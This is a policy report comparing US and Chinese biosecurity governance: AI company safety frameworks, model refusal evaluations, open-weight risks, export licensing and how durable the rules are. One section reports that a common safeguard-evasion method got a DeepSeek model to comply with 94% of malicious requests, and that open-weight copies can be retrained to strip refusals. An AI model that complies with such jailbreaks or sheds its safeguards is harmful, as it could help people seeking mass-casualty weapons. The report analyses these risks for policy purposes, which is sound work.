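The most detailed rules on AI and biological weapons are those that companies have written for themselves. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework 3* sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it could significantly help someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's model of the same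 name had not reached this level.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been more cautious about some of their models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution. Each company uses its own definition, so being below Google's level does not mean the same thing as being below OpenAI's.

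CTC Sentinel argues that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results. This is true under federal law, but California now requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, which lets the state enforce part of a company's policy.

Chinese developers have made looser promises. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with a state-linked secretariat, published safety commitments in December 2024. An expanded version in July 2025 added a commitment to prevent risks from the most advanced AI, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

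The closest Chinese match to the American thresholds comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. The framework covers biological risk, among other areas, and sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested a range of models against the framework and could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. However, the framework does not govern releases by DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two of China's leading developers.

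Since neither government wrote these policies, a declaration should describe them as company commitments, if it mentions them at all.

### How reliably models refuse

Published comparisons suggest that Chinese models refuse dangerous requests less reliably than leading American ones, but few of them isolate biology. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with several American models. When the testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The requests covered malicious use in general. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI, so independent confirmation is important.

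In an independent evaluation published in 2026, researchers tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Moonshot had released the model without a safety evaluation and with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Its knowledge of potentially dangerous science was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused significantly fewer requests.

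This result casts doubt on whether China's existing rules are enough, because its binding measures and national standard were both in force when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. The result does not show that Moonshot broke either, since neither mentions biological weapons and both concern services offered to the public rather than downloadable files. A low refusal rate does not prove that a model would be useful to a terrorist, because a model can answer a question badly, and over-cautious models also refuse requests from legitimate scientists.

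CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, soon after its release in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking and does not show whether K3 is safer than K2.5 in biology.

### The trial of novices

A refusal test measures what a model will say, but making a biological weapon also takes difficult hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the best experiment so far on whether AI helps with that work. Between June and August 2025, it randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses.

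Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

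The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent virologist over a summer. It provides much less evidence about people who already have training, or about teams working for a year. The models tested are also more than a year old, and their successors are much more capable. A declaration should therefore say that AI "could" lower the barriers to making a biological weapon, which both governments already accept, not that it has.

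### Open-weight models

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the company that runs the model, which can monitor requests, block users and correct mistakes. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up that control over every copy that other people run. They can also retrain their copies and weaken the model's refusals.

Chinese developers have made open release central to their business. One of their open models, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese government says that people around the world have downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic remain closed, although American companies also publish some weights. Before OpenAI published weights in August 2025, it retrained the model to see how dangerous the model could become in biology. OpenAI concluded that the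 model stayed below the company's "High" threshold.

Neither government restricts the open release of AI models on biological grounds. The American AI Action Plan encourages open models, partly so that other countries build on American rather than Chinese technology. In China, version 2.0 of the Framework warns that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposes stronger assessment of security flaws that spread from open models, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying". China's binding measures apply when a company offers a chatbot to the public in China, and they probably do not cover a model that a user in another country downloads and runs.

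The Chinese advice on training data may suit open models better than any other safeguard, because a user can't easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this idea by training models on data from which text related to biological threats had been filtered. The filtered models resisted later training on the missing material much better than models with conventional safeguards did, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models were small, so it is uncertain whether filtering would work as well at the scale of Kimi K3. Still, filtering is one measure that both Chinese guidance and Western research support.

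An agreement to restrict open weights looks unlikely. China would give up far more than the United States, and Chinese officials could suspect that American companies simply wanted fewer free competitors. A commitment to test models for biological dangers before publishing their weights would be easier to accept, because developers would still decide whether to release them.

### AI tools built for biology

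The rules barely cover specialised biological AI tools, which researchers use to study disease and design drugs. In September 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used one to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria but can't infect people, and that 16 of the designs produced working viruses.

Biological design tools fall well below the training-compute thresholds in state law. Evo 2, one of the largest, took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly a fiftieth of California's threshold. Biden's revoked order used a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and no federal rule has replaced it. China's generative AI measures probably don't apply either, because a design tool that scientists download is not a service to the general public. The passage in version 2.0 of the Framework that comes closest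 to covering these tools is about the ethics of making biological information more widely accessible.

Developers have therefore had to decide for themselves whether to add safeguards. Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but this appears to be unusual. In early 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, found safeguards in only about 3% of the roughly 370 biological AI models it examined. Many of the rest are probably harmless. A tool that predicts how a protein folds, for example, may need no safeguards, but it is difficult for a regulator to identify the few models that do.

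A declaration referring only to "general-purpose AI models" would leave these tools out, while one referring to "AI" would seem to cover them even though neither country has a rule for them. For now, the governments could say they will study the question.

### Whether agreement about the risk is enough

Washington and Beijing arguably already agree about the danger. The AI Action Plan and the Framework both say that AI could help malicious people make biological weapons. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. At a meeting in London in April 2026, leading scientists from China and the West called on governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua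 University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published a report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, including a chapter on whether China and the United States can curb it.

Officials in both countries accept that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but they have put their binding rules and most of their recent effort elsewhere. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six risks from AI in an article summarised by HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The list included political manipulation, cyberattacks and leaks of secrets, but not biological weapons. The American order of June 2026 concentrated on cyber capabilities.

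| | United States (federal) | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | No developer | Developers of the largest models | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| What conduct the rule covers | Voluntary testing, which can include biology | Planning for catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons | Preventing illegal content; biological weapons not named |
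| What happens on breach | Nothing | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Correction orders, suspension, fines |
| What an outsider can see | Some test reports | Companies' frameworks and reports | The rules and lists of registered services, but few test results or penalties |

China could say that its law requires providers of public AI services to prevent illegal content, and that helping someone obtain a biological weapon is illegal. The United States could not match that, because federal law puts no such duty on providers. It could say that a government body tests models for biological dangers, but China could not clearly say the same, given what Wang said about the lack of regular testing. At present, the only statement both governments could accurately make is that they recognise the risk.

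A statement that AI "could" help terrorists would give the experts an agreed starting point for the exchange on testing that Bessent has proposed, and would make it awkward for a later government to deny the danger. But it would not require any developer to change anything. Unlike the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, it does not specify what anyone will do about the danger.

Each government could impose a modest testing duty on developers without a new statute. China could add biological weapons to the risks in its national standard, with a separate pass mark so that a model could not pass on its overall average while failing on this risk. The United States could refuse to buy general-purpose models for federal use unless CAISI had tested them for biological dangers, which would be binding in the same way as the funding condition on synthetic DNA. The two governments could then declare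 that they both require developers to test certain models for biological dangers. In China these would be the models behind registered public services, and in the United States they would be the models that the government buys.

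## Export controls on biological materials, equipment and know-how

Someone who wants to grow a pathogen, with or without help from an AI model, may try to buy the starting culture and equipment abroad. The United States and China both require a licence to export the most dangerous agents, regardless of who funds the work, so their export rules are more alike than their rules on DNA synthesis or AI models. But each government also restricts biological trade to protect itself against the other, and neither wants to issue a declaration that seems to accept the other's restrictions.

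### How an American licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which require exporters to consider the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

Each controlled item has a code on the Commerce Control List. Code 1C351 covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, 1C353 covers genetic elements and modified organisms, and 2B352 covers equipment such as fermenters, containment cabinets and DNA synthesizers. Related entries cover software and know-how. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS adopts new chembio controls, finalizes automated peptide synthesizers rule* (2024), BIS added single-use centrifugal separators in December 2024, following an Australia Group decision. It did so because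 it thought these separators, which drug makers increasingly use, were as open to abuse as the older kind.

The destination matters more for equipment than for agents. Exporters need a licence to send a culture of anthrax bacteria to any country, even Canada, whereas they need one to send a large sealed fermenter to China but generally not to members of the Australia Group.

The recipient can matter more than either. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk, and exporters usually need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, however ordinary. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* describes the case of Plexon, a Texas company that sold eight systems for recording brain activity, worth about $180,000, to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. BIS had put the academy on the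 list in December 2021. In August 2026 Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended for five years and will waive if the company passes an audit and commits no further violations.

An exporter also needs a licence for any item, listed or not, if it knows that the item will help someone make a biological weapon. This "catch-all" rule applies to laboratory freezers as well as pathogens.

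A company can export know-how without sending anything abroad. If it shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Boston, US regulations generally treat that as an export to China. Published information and most university research intended for publication fall outside the controls.

### The instrument controls of January 2025

BIS added a different sort of control in *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025), which took effect on 16 January that year. The rule covers advanced flow cytometers, which measure many properties of single cells at once, mass spectrometers specially designed to analyse whole proteins, and the technology for developing or producing either instrument. Exports to close allies need no licence, but BIS reviews applications to export to China with a presumption of denial.

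These instruments can produce large, high-quality biological datasets, and BIS's main worry was that countries of concern would use the data to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons". Because biological weapons come last and are qualified by "possibly", the rule is better evidence of military competition than of an effort to keep pathogens from terrorists. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licences a year.

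A final version of the rule cleared White House review in December 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025), but BIS does not appear to have published it. A declaration should therefore treat the January 2025 text as current.

### How a Chinese licence works

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020, and the State Council's regulation on dual-use items and the unified control list followed on 1 December 2024. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) decides on licences.

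MOFCOM and the customs authority also publish a yearly licensing catalogue that exporters use at the border. The 2026 edition, MOFCOM's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), took effect on 1 January. A declaration should cite the control list rather than the catalogue, because the catalogue text in ChemRadar's *更新中華人民共和國雙用物品和技術進出口許可證管理目錄(2026年最新版)* (2026) indicates that the list prevails if the two differ.

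A Chinese exporter must tell MOFCOM who will use the item and for what, and support this with documents from the end user or its government. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without permission. MOFCOM can also put foreign buyers on a control list that works much like the American Entity List. In June 2026 it added 20 Japanese organisations, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, citing national security and non-proliferation duties (MOFCOM, 2026).

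Chinese law has a catch-all rule too. Article 12 of the Export Control Law requires an exporter to get permission for an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. The "should know" standard makes it harder for an exporter to excuse itself by not asking questions. The American rules have a similar effect because they define knowledge to include being aware that something is highly probable.

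The two countries word their controls on genetic material differently. Alexanian and colleagues found that the control lists of the United States and other Australia Group members cover any gene specific to a listed virus, while China's 2002 biological export rules covered sequences "associated with the pathogenicity" of listed microorganisms. A gene unique to a listed virus but with no part in disease would clearly fall under the American wording but perhaps not the Chinese. MOFCOM says the new unified list left the scope of control unchanged, so the difference probably remains.

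These export rules also narrow the gap in China's rules on synthetic DNA. A Chinese supplier needs a licence to ship a controlled sequence to Boston, so it has to know whether an export order contains such a sequence, but it has no such duty for an order from Shanghai. Alexanian and colleagues found that many countries likewise include genetic material on their export control lists but only whole pathogens on their domestic lists. They argue that governments should extend the domestic controls to genetic material.

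The main Chinese change of 2026 is still a proposal. An October draft would ban some exports of pathogen technology by amending a separate catalogue that covers technology. Greenberg Traurig reports that exporters have had to register the listed technologies before export since the day the draft appeared, even though comments stayed open until 15 November. The draft's exceptions for some drug-development work do not apply to the pathogen technology.

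The same draft would require a licence to export the weights of the largest AI models, but proposes automatic approval for open release. The requirement would apply to models based on their size, the computing power used to train them or their place in public rankings, not their biological risk. In the United States, by contrast, a November rule on AI chips rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have controlled some model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

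### Two exports in each direction

Suppose an American company wants to sell an anthrax culture and a sealed 50-litre fermenter to a vaccine laboratory in Beijing, and a Chinese company wants to sell the same items to a laboratory in Maryland.

| Step | From the United States to China | From China to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Culture: 1C351. Fermenter: 2B352, which covers sealed models of 20 litres or more | Culture: listed as a pathogen. Fermenter: controlled if it meets the technical limits in the unified list |
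| End-user check | Entity List and other lists; for orders above $50,000, normally a statement from MOFCOM about the end user | End user's documents and promise on use; MOFCOM's control list; no sale to US military users |
| Licence decision | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy departments, normally within 90 days | MOFCOM, with other bodies where necessary, within 45 working days |
| Main test | Whether the export would materially help a weapons programme or China's military | National security, international duties, the item's sensitivity, the end user and the end use |
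| Penalty for exporting without a licence | Civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations; loss of export privileges | Fine of 5 to 10 times the value of the illegal business, or 500,000 to 5 million yuan for small deals; suspension of business; criminal liability in serious cases |

BIS does not reliably meet the American deadline at present. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that BIS processed applications more slowly than usual over the eighteen months it covers, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

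If the Maryland laboratory belonged to the US Army, the Chinese seller could not export either item, even for vaccine research. China has banned all dual-use exports to American military users since December 2024. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of some related mineral controls, but the military ban stayed in force, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported.

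The two licensing offices already deal with each other. The United States has long asked MOFCOM for end-user statements on larger licensed sales to China, and a 2004 understanding covers visits by American officials to Chinese buyers. American officials have often complained of delays, but the arrangement shows that each side can help the other check a shipment without agreeing on trade policy.

US enforcement is more visible to outsiders than Chinese enforcement. In 2002 the chemical company Sigma-Aldrich agreed to pay $1.76 million over unlicensed exports of biological toxins by a business it had bought. In 2003 a Texas jury convicted the plague researcher Thomas Butler on charges that included sending plague bacteria to Tanzania without a licence. Most of the charges concerned money, and nobody accused him of helping to make a weapon. There appears to be no published Chinese case about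 the illegal export of a listed pathogen, which could mean good compliance, weak enforcement or less publicity.

### What the treaty says about transfers

Article III of the BWC forbids parties to transfer biological weapons, or the agents and equipment for them, to "any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids helping any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Article X gives parties the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development.

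Either article could apply to the same fermenter. The treaty gives governments no method for telling a peaceful buyer from a dangerous one, and no BWC body rules on refused licences. Alexanian and colleagues point out that later review conferences named effective national export controls as an appropriate way to carry out Article III. The UN Security Council went further in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have such controls.

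The United States emphasises Article III. Its best argument is that a government cannot keep its promise about "any recipient whatsoever" unless it checks recipients before the goods leave. In the 1980s an American culture collection sent anthrax bacteria to Iraq with the Commerce Department's approval, and Iraq used one of those strains in its weapons programme. The buyers had said they were doing ordinary research. On this view the Australia Group carries out the treaty, because its members control the same items and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused, so a buyer refused by one member can't simply buy from another.

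Beijing emphasises Article X of the BWC, and its best argument is that export controls treat parties to the convention unequally. Germany and China have the same obligations under the BWC, but US exporters can ship a fermenter to Germany without a licence and need one to ship it to China. This difference follows membership of the Australia Group, to which China does not belong. China has proposed bringing export controls and peaceful cooperation into a single system under the BWC, where every party would have a say.

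China also has a practical reason to care about export controls. Wang and van der Kley found in *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools* that Chinese laboratories still depend on Western suppliers for high-quality DNA assembly kits and long-read sequencing machines, although China has caught up in short-read sequencing. The Chinese government will therefore naturally see a new licence requirement as a threat to its hospitals and drug companies as well as its army.

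The Iraqi case justifies licensing anthrax cultures, but it does not justify a presumption against selling China an instrument because the data it produces might help China's military. China's objection to unequal treatment is fair when applied to fermenters, but China licenses much the same items itself, and its blanket ban on American military users applies even to peaceful work. Both governments accept that a state may check where a pathogen is going. A declaration cannot settle their disagreement over whether a state may also restrict biological trade to slow a rival.

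### American restrictions aimed at China

Controls meant to keep weapons from terrorists depend mainly on the item and what the buyer will do with it, while controls aimed at a rival depend mainly on the buyer's nationality. Most of the newer American measures are aimed at a rival.

The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", or hiring a contractor that uses such equipment or services for the federal work, according to Mayer Brown's *Biotechnology and National Security* (2026). The White House budget office is due to publish the first list of these companies by 18 December 2026.

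The government's evidence for such designations has sometimes been weak. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contractor to American drug companies, on its list of Chinese military companies, which is one route to a BIOSECURE designation. A federal judge blocked the listing in August. According to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026), the Pentagon had misread the share of a state-linked fund's portfolio invested in WuXi, 5.32%, as the fund's stake in the company. That stake was closer to 0.001%. The budget office could still name WuXi through the act's other route, which does not depend on the Pentagon's list.

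The US may add investment limits to its export controls. The Treasury's October proposal covers work on export-controlled agents and on new agents with similar effects, but also vaccines, biofuels, sequencing technology and automated laboratories, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). Only the work on agents has much to do with biological weapons. A separate bill in Congress would also bring pharmaceutical licensing deals under Treasury review, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent "Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China"* (2026).

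Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also prohibited transferring human genomic data on as few as 100 Americans to China and five other countries. The rule applies even if the sender has removed the names, because of fears that modern methods can still identify people from their genomes.

Trade negotiators have bargained over one broad American measure. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule extending its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended the rule under the trade truce, and in November 2026 prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Neither government appears to have offered to drop its licensing requirements for pathogens in the same talks, which is a good reason to keep a declaration on transfers separate from trade negotiations.

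### Chinese control of human genetic resources

China's most developed biological restrictions cover samples and data collected from its own population. Since 1998, the government has required approval to send human genetic resources abroad. Regulations from 2019 forbid foreign-controlled organisations from collecting or storing Chinese genetic resources, and give the Chinese partner in any international project full access to the data.

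Article 57 of the Biosecurity Law also requires anyone who gives Chinese human genetic data to a foreign organisation to report the transfer first and submit a copy of the data. Foreign organisations that break the rules on genetic resources can be fined up to 10 million yuan. According to *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* (Nye and Sun), the National Health Commission released draft rules in May 2026 that would require researchers to deposit Chinese human genetic data in a state repository in Beijing before publishing it abroad.

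Nye and Sun describe this as a one-way system. Chinese scientists can freely use GenBank, the American public database of genetic sequences, while foreign scientists cannot use Chinese data on similar terms. They add that the American limits are narrower because they apply to a short list of countries, whereas China's apply to every foreigner. Their description of the rules is persuasive, but a Chinese official could reply that China offers everyone a licensing procedure, while the United States prohibits certain transfers to China outright.

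Almost none of this protects anyone from a biological weapon. Some officials worry that population data could help a state design a weapon against a particular ethnic group, but this remains speculative because people within any such group vary so much genetically. Both governments mostly want to protect privacy, research advantages and future industries, and these aims don't belong in a declaration about weapons.

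### A narrow statement on transfers

Several obvious wordings for matching commitments would not work. "Both countries allow the free exchange of biological materials for peaceful purposes" would be false for both. "Both countries license exports of biological equipment" would mislead readers about the United States, which exempts many destinations. The United States would have to abandon its current treatment of China if it promised to control exports "in a non-discriminatory manner", and China would be endorsing that treatment if it accepted a reference to "legitimate national security restrictions".

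Each government could instead state that it requires a licence to export the dangerous agents named in the declaration to any country, and that exporters must also seek permission to export any other item if they know it will help someone make a biological weapon. Each would promise to keep both requirements. The first requirement depends on the item and the second on its use, so neither depends on the buyer's nationality. The second would still cover a fermenter being sent to a terrorist group.

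Resolution 1540 is a better reference for this statement than Article III or Article X of the BWC. Both governments voted for the resolution, and it deals directly with terrorists and other non-state actors, whereas citing Article III alone would sound like Washington's position and citing Article X alone would sound like Beijing's. Each government's declaration should add that it takes no position on any other trade, investment or data restriction. Otherwise, China could read the American declaration as a promise to limit export controls to weapons, and the United States could cite the Chinese one as acceptance of US licensing policy.

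## How long each country's rules are likely to last

Before officials rely on a promise to keep a rule in force, they will want to know how easily the other government could drop it. American rules on synthesis screening and oversight of high-risk research are fragile because they rest on presidential orders, but Congress has put the rules on weapons, select agents and exports into law. China's rules rest on a statute, the Biosecurity Law, but much of it has little effect until a ministry writes the details. The common view that American biosecurity rules are fragile and Chinese ones are firm is therefore only partly right.

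### The American record since 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was mainly about AI, but section 4.4(b) dealt with synthetic DNA. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, that section required agencies to set screening standards, develop a way to stress-test suppliers' methods, and make screening a condition of life sciences funding. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework and finished it two days late.

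President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and 120 days to do the same for the government's 2024 policy on high-risk research. The deadlines and delays in this table are based on the signing date.

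| Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | Screening framework due 27 April 2024 |
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP releases the framework | 2 days late |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | 448 days after Biden signed it |
| 5 May 2025 | Trump signs Order 14292 | 9 days after the screening condition was due to start, and 1 day before the 2024 research policy was due to start |
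| 3 August 2025 | Deadline for a new screening framework | Missed |
| 2 September 2025 | Deadline for a new research policy | Missed |
| 1 November 2025 | Deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding | No strategy appears to be public |
| 28 July 2026 | White House releases the research policy | 329 days late |
| 5 November 2026 | White House releases the screening policy | 459 days late |

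Counting to 20 July, the date on the document, would make the research policy 321 days late.

The missing strategy matters because it was supposed to cover research that federal funding rules do not reach. The order called for a plan to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal funding, and for a legislative proposal if the government lacked the powers it needed. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

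These delays don't seem to reflect a change of aim. Trump's order calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same phrase as in Biden's order, and the policy that eventually followed was stricter than the one it replaced. When Trump signed the order, NTI's *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise* placed it in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition" of work against biological threats. American aims on screening have therefore been steadier than the documents that put them into effect. A foreign government can take some reassurance from that, but for most of this period it could not have relied on any particular document.

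### What applied in the meantime

The order was fairly clear about dangerous gain-of-function research, because it told agencies to suspend federal funding for it. On 18 June 2025, NIH gave institutions twelve days to review all their funded projects and report any that qualified, according to Elliott (2025).

The rules for other high-risk research were less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy. The order required OSTP to replace that policy but did not specify whether institutions should follow it until then.

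Specialists disagreed about whether the 2024 screening framework still applied. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats it as in place until OSTP revised it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, by three RAND researchers, calls the funding requirements "countermanded", and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" the framework. On 2 October 2026, Ram was still telling companies to expect its next stage on 13 October.

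The text of the order narrowly supports the first reading. The order did not withdraw the 2024 framework, but it directed funding agencies to make researchers use suppliers that followed the "updated" version, which did not exist for another eighteen months. In early 2026, an American diplomat could not have said with confidence whether the United States required screening.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* also says that Trump's May 2025 order revoked Biden's order, but the May order does not mention Biden's. The mistake matters to a drafter because the screening framework stayed in effect for at least 105 days after the order that created it was revoked. Revoking an order does not automatically cancel the policies that agencies have issued under it, so a drafter needs to check each policy separately.

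### How American measures end

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, without giving notice or a reason. While an order is in force, outsiders can do little to make the government follow it. Like most executive orders, Order 14292 states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a university or supplier would have had little prospect of suing over the missed deadlines.

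Agencies can rewrite their own policies almost as easily. As NTI points out, the November screening policy is executive policy that a later administration can revise. It takes full effect only about fifteen months before the next president takes office in January 2029. Grant conditions are a little harder to change, because a condition in an award normally stays for the life of the award unless the agency amends or waives it.

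Regulations usually take longer to change. An agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which is why the 2025 changes to the select agent lists followed proposals dating back to 2020. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of this procedure. The Commerce Department's controls on laboratory instruments took effect the day it published them, and it could remove them just as quickly.

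A court can end a measure that both the President and Congress want to keep. A court blocked the Pentagon's listing of WuXi AppTec less than two months after the company sued. The Pentagon then removed the company from the list but kept the option of putting it back, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Regulations have also become easier to challenge since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

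Only Congress can repeal a statute, but statutes can also expire. The federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists lapsed on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it.

A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and it took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times. Chinese officials know this case well and could reasonably question whether American statutes are as dependable as Washington claims.

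### What Congress has already put into law

Three of the American rules that matter most to a declaration are set by statute: the ban on biological weapons, the select agent programme and export licensing. The select agent programme rests on two acts from 2002, so the departments that run it can change its lists but cannot close it.

Even Order 14292 has some statutory support. It cites section 6627 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code as authority for rewriting the research policy and for ending funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China. That statute would still apply if a future president revoked the order.

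Members of Congress have tried to put the whole order into law. LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB3677* (2025) describes one bill from 3 June 2025, and LegiPlex records another, H.R. 4729, from 23 July. Neither appears to have passed, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

American screening policy was fragile partly by design. In 2007 the government convened officials from several agencies to consider how to control synthetic DNA. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, they chose voluntary guidance because it was easier to update than legislation as the science changed and did not require a new regulator.

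A badly worded statute can remain in force long after its flaws are known. The smallpox ban that Congress passed in 2004 defined the virus to include derivatives with more than 85% of its gene sequence. That definition arguably covered vaccinia, the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA manufacturers feared that filling an ordinary order might be a serious felony. The government's own biosecurity advisers recommended repeal in December 2006, but twenty years later the section is still in force.

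### How firm the Chinese statute is

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can change Chinese law quickly. It has about 170 members and normally meets every two months. A bill usually goes through three readings, but the committee may pass a minor or uncontroversial amendment after one.

The April 2024 amendment shows how little formality this can involve. In 2023 the government had moved responsibility for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the National Health Commission, and the amendment changed the Biosecurity Law's wording to match. It did not alter the ban on biological weapons. The committee made the change in a decision that also amended laws on farm technology and the protection of minors, and the decision took effect the same day.

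The history of China's Biosecurity Law suggests that the speed of lawmaking there depends on what the leadership wants. According to NPC Observer, the five-year plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee put the law in Category III, for bills that need further study. The committee first discussed a draft in October 2019. After the Covid-19 outbreak, the law moved to the top category of a special plan on public health, and the committee adopted it in October 2020.

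China's leaders therefore face fewer obstacles to changing a statute than an American president does, because they don't need an opposition party's votes and Chinese courts cannot strike a statute down. The Biosecurity Law leaves major biosecurity decisions to the central leadership body for national security, a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs. The law is durable mainly because the party supports it, and there is no sign that this support is changing. The Standing Committee had amended the Criminal Law twelve times by the end of 2023, and the changes that concerned biosecurity mostly added offences.

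The more serious weakness is in the rules beneath the statute. The list that should define the Biosecurity Law's tiers for high-risk research is missing, so a foreign government cannot count on those tiers. Other rules, such as the 2005 catalogue of animal pathogens, stay in force long after they need updating. The government often revises the details of rules in areas it has made a priority. In November 2026 the National Health Commission rewrote the 2023 implementing rules on human genetic resources, changing the procedures for approval and filing, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*.

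Ministries can also change how a law applies without amending it. On 26 December 2022 the National Health Commission announced that it would stop applying the strictest class of disease controls to Covid-19, and the change took effect thirteen days later. The Infectious Diseases Law did not need amending because it let the commission decide, with the State Council's approval, which diseases needed those controls. A similar decision could move a pathogen to a lower class in the laboratory catalogue.

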